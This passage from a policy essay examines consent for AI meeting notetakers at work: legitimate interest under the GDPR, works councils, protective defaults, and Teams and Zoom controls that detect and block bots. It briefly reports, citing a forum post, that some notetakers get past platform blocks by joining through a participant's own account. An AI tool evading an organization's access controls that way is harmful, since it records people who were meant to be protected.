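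Oh and colleagues also tested a better way of asking, in which Jarvis raises its hand and waits for somebody to let it speak. Of the 23 people who tried the agent, ten preferred this mode, five preferred that it speak on its own and eight said it depended. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but the longest tenth of waits lasted more than 50 seconds. On average, participants thought the wait was worth it. They always tried the hand-raising mode second, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people will tolerate a request for permission when it comes at the right moment.

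However, the raised hand controls only when Jarvis speaks. The agent is already listening, and it needs only one person's permission to correct somebody else. One participant found repeated corrections "a little embarrassing" even in a research session, with no boss present whose opinion might affect the participant's pay.

### What can replace consent at work

According to the law firm Heuking (2026), Bavaria's data protection authority expects legitimate interest to matter more than consent for transcription at work, provided that the employer can show why it needs the transcript. The employer will struggle to show this if handwritten minutes would do.

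Employers that rely on legitimate interest also have obligations. The Working Party wanted them to choose the least intrusive method and to limit monitoring by place, type of data and time. An employer using a notetaker could set several limits, each of which would protect people better than another "agree" button: record only project meetings, exclude appraisals and grievances, delete transcripts after 30 days, and forbid managers to use them to judge performance.

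The GDPR also lets countries set rules for workplace data by law or through collective agreements. A union or a works council, which employees elect to represent them, can negotiate limits for everyone. This solves part of the problem that individual consent can't, because the representatives can refuse without any one worker having to stand out. A majority may still accept recording that a few colleagues strongly dislike, so the private stop button remains useful.

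### The case for tools that workers bring themselves

There is a good argument that these rules would do more harm than the recordings. An IT department gets the blame for a data breach but seldom for the hours staff lose waiting for a decision, so refusing is its safest choice. Workers know which tasks waste their time, and the engineers at Microsoft who took up coding agents appear to have got more done. At many companies, a central committee might have taken months to approve such tools.

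Notes matter most to people who have trouble attending or following a meeting, such as a part-time employee who works on other days, a colleague in another time zone or someone who can't easily listen and write at once. If every recording needs fresh agreement from everyone, a deaf employee may have to explain a disability to a new group of people each week, which would burden someone the rules ought to protect. Even UNC Charlotte, which tells hosts not to admit unattended bots, accepts that people may have a legitimate need for outside notetakers.

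Constant consent requests also wear people out. Im and colleagues warn that complicated consent steps everywhere would have "extraordinary costs" for users. In the cookie experiments, many people seemed to accept out of habit, and there's no reason to expect someone who is late for a call to read more carefully. A company could follow every rule on asking and still collect thousands of clicks that don't reflect real consent.

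This last objection is right about prompts but doesn't justify auto-join. Van Bael & Bellis' *EDPB Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default* explains that, without default settings, people would face more options than they could understand. A protective default reduces the number of prompts, because a notetaker that stays out of a meeting until someone wants it there doesn't have to ask about the meetings it doesn't join.

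The proposed rule should make a larger concession to the argument about slow IT departments. Maria is the only person affected when she opens an account and transcribes her own voice memos, so consent gives no reason to make her ask permission, though the organization may have separate security reasons to stop her. The rule therefore requires approval only when a product starts to handle other people's data, for example by reading her calendar. A deadline would make it fairer. If the administrator hadn't answered within ten working days, Maria's team could use the notetaker in its own meetings, with notice and a stop button, until the administrator decided. Administrators would also have to let workers request products, and should publish how long requests take.

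An administrator's approval must not replace other people's choices. A company-wide license shows workers that their employer trusts the supplier, but it doesn't mean that everyone in a meeting has agreed to be recorded.

### Vendors, employers and meeting platforms

Only the companies that make notetakers can fully control how a summary link works, what an email contains and whether deletion is complete. They also have the most to lose, because nearly every rule slows their growth. A company that adopted the rules alone would give its competitors an advantage, so regulators would have to apply the same standard to every company and use test accounts to check compliance.

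Employers can decide which products staff use and which meetings nobody may record, but they have less control over visitors. Zoom's *Administrative Settings for Automated Meeting Tools* warns that banning a tool on an organization's account does not stop outsiders from bringing it to its meetings. A separate control now goes further by limiting which apps can join. On March 12, 2026, Virginia Commonwealth University began letting only approved apps join the Zoom meetings it hosts, because its list of individually blocked apps was growing too fast.

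Meeting platforms are in the best position to control visible bots, because every bot has to join through them, even one connected to a former employee's personal calendar. Microsoft has recently made Teams much stricter. Its *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026) said that bot detection would be on by default for all organizations, with the rollout expected to finish by the end of October. When Teams detects an outside bot, it labels the bot and holds it in the lobby, whatever the meeting's usual lobby settings. According to Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization*, the organizer sees a reminder of the risks and has to admit the bot explicitly.

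Administrators are also getting an option to block detected bots outright. Microsoft expected to complete the rollout by the end of November (*Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings*, 2026). The option is off by default, which is reasonable because some organizations and their clients rely on outside notetakers.

Microsoft acknowledges that Teams fails to detect some bots and sometimes mistakes a person for one. When Teams mislabels a person, the organizer has to let them in and correct the label. The companies that make bots also have a reason to make them harder to detect.

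Zoom puts more weight on showing who brought the software. Since February 23, 2026, it has required each outside app to be tied to a user, according to its *Requiring authorization for meetings joined outside of an app's account*. Hosts can still hold bots in a waiting room if they or their administrators have turned it on. Zoom also shows an icon when an app begins to take content from a meeting. Anyone who clicks the icon can see which app is running, what it is taking and who is using it. The icon informs non-users better than a bot's name in the participant list does, but it appears only after the app has begun taking content.

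Other defenses shut out people as well as software. Zoom's *Prevent Uninvited Automated Meeting Tools and Participants with Account Settings* notes that requiring sign-in excludes anyone without a Zoom account, and that end-to-end encryption disables captions. A host who encrypted a call to protect colleagues from a notetaker could leave a deaf colleague unable to follow it. Some notetakers also get past blocks by joining through a participant's own signed-in account, according to a post in *How do I disable AI Notetakers*, a discussion on Zoom's forum.

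None of these entry controls stops a program like Granola, which records on one user's device. Zoom can add an inaudible mark to meeting audio to help trace a leaked recording, but a leaked transcript contains no audio to trace. The rules on notice would have to bind the company that makes such software, and employers could perhaps require those notices before approving it.

Platforms also sell their own notetakers. At VCU, Zoom's AI Companion became the only authorized notetaker, and Stony Brook University's *Preventing 3rd Party AI Tools From Accessing Your Meetings* likewise directs people to it. This is reasonable, since the university already has a contract with Zoom and can keep the data within its own account. But a platform that holds back competitors' bots while its own assistant records freely gains customers without asking any more people for consent. Teams' detection doesn't solve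 this problem either, because it applies only to bots from outside the organization, according to Topedia's *Meeting Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams* (2026).

The platforms should therefore apply the rules on notice and stopping to every recording they can detect, starting with their own. Teams and Zoom mainly let the host decide whether to admit or remove a bot. Zoom already shows everyone in the meeting, through an icon, a list of the apps capturing what they say, and it could put a private stop button beside each one.
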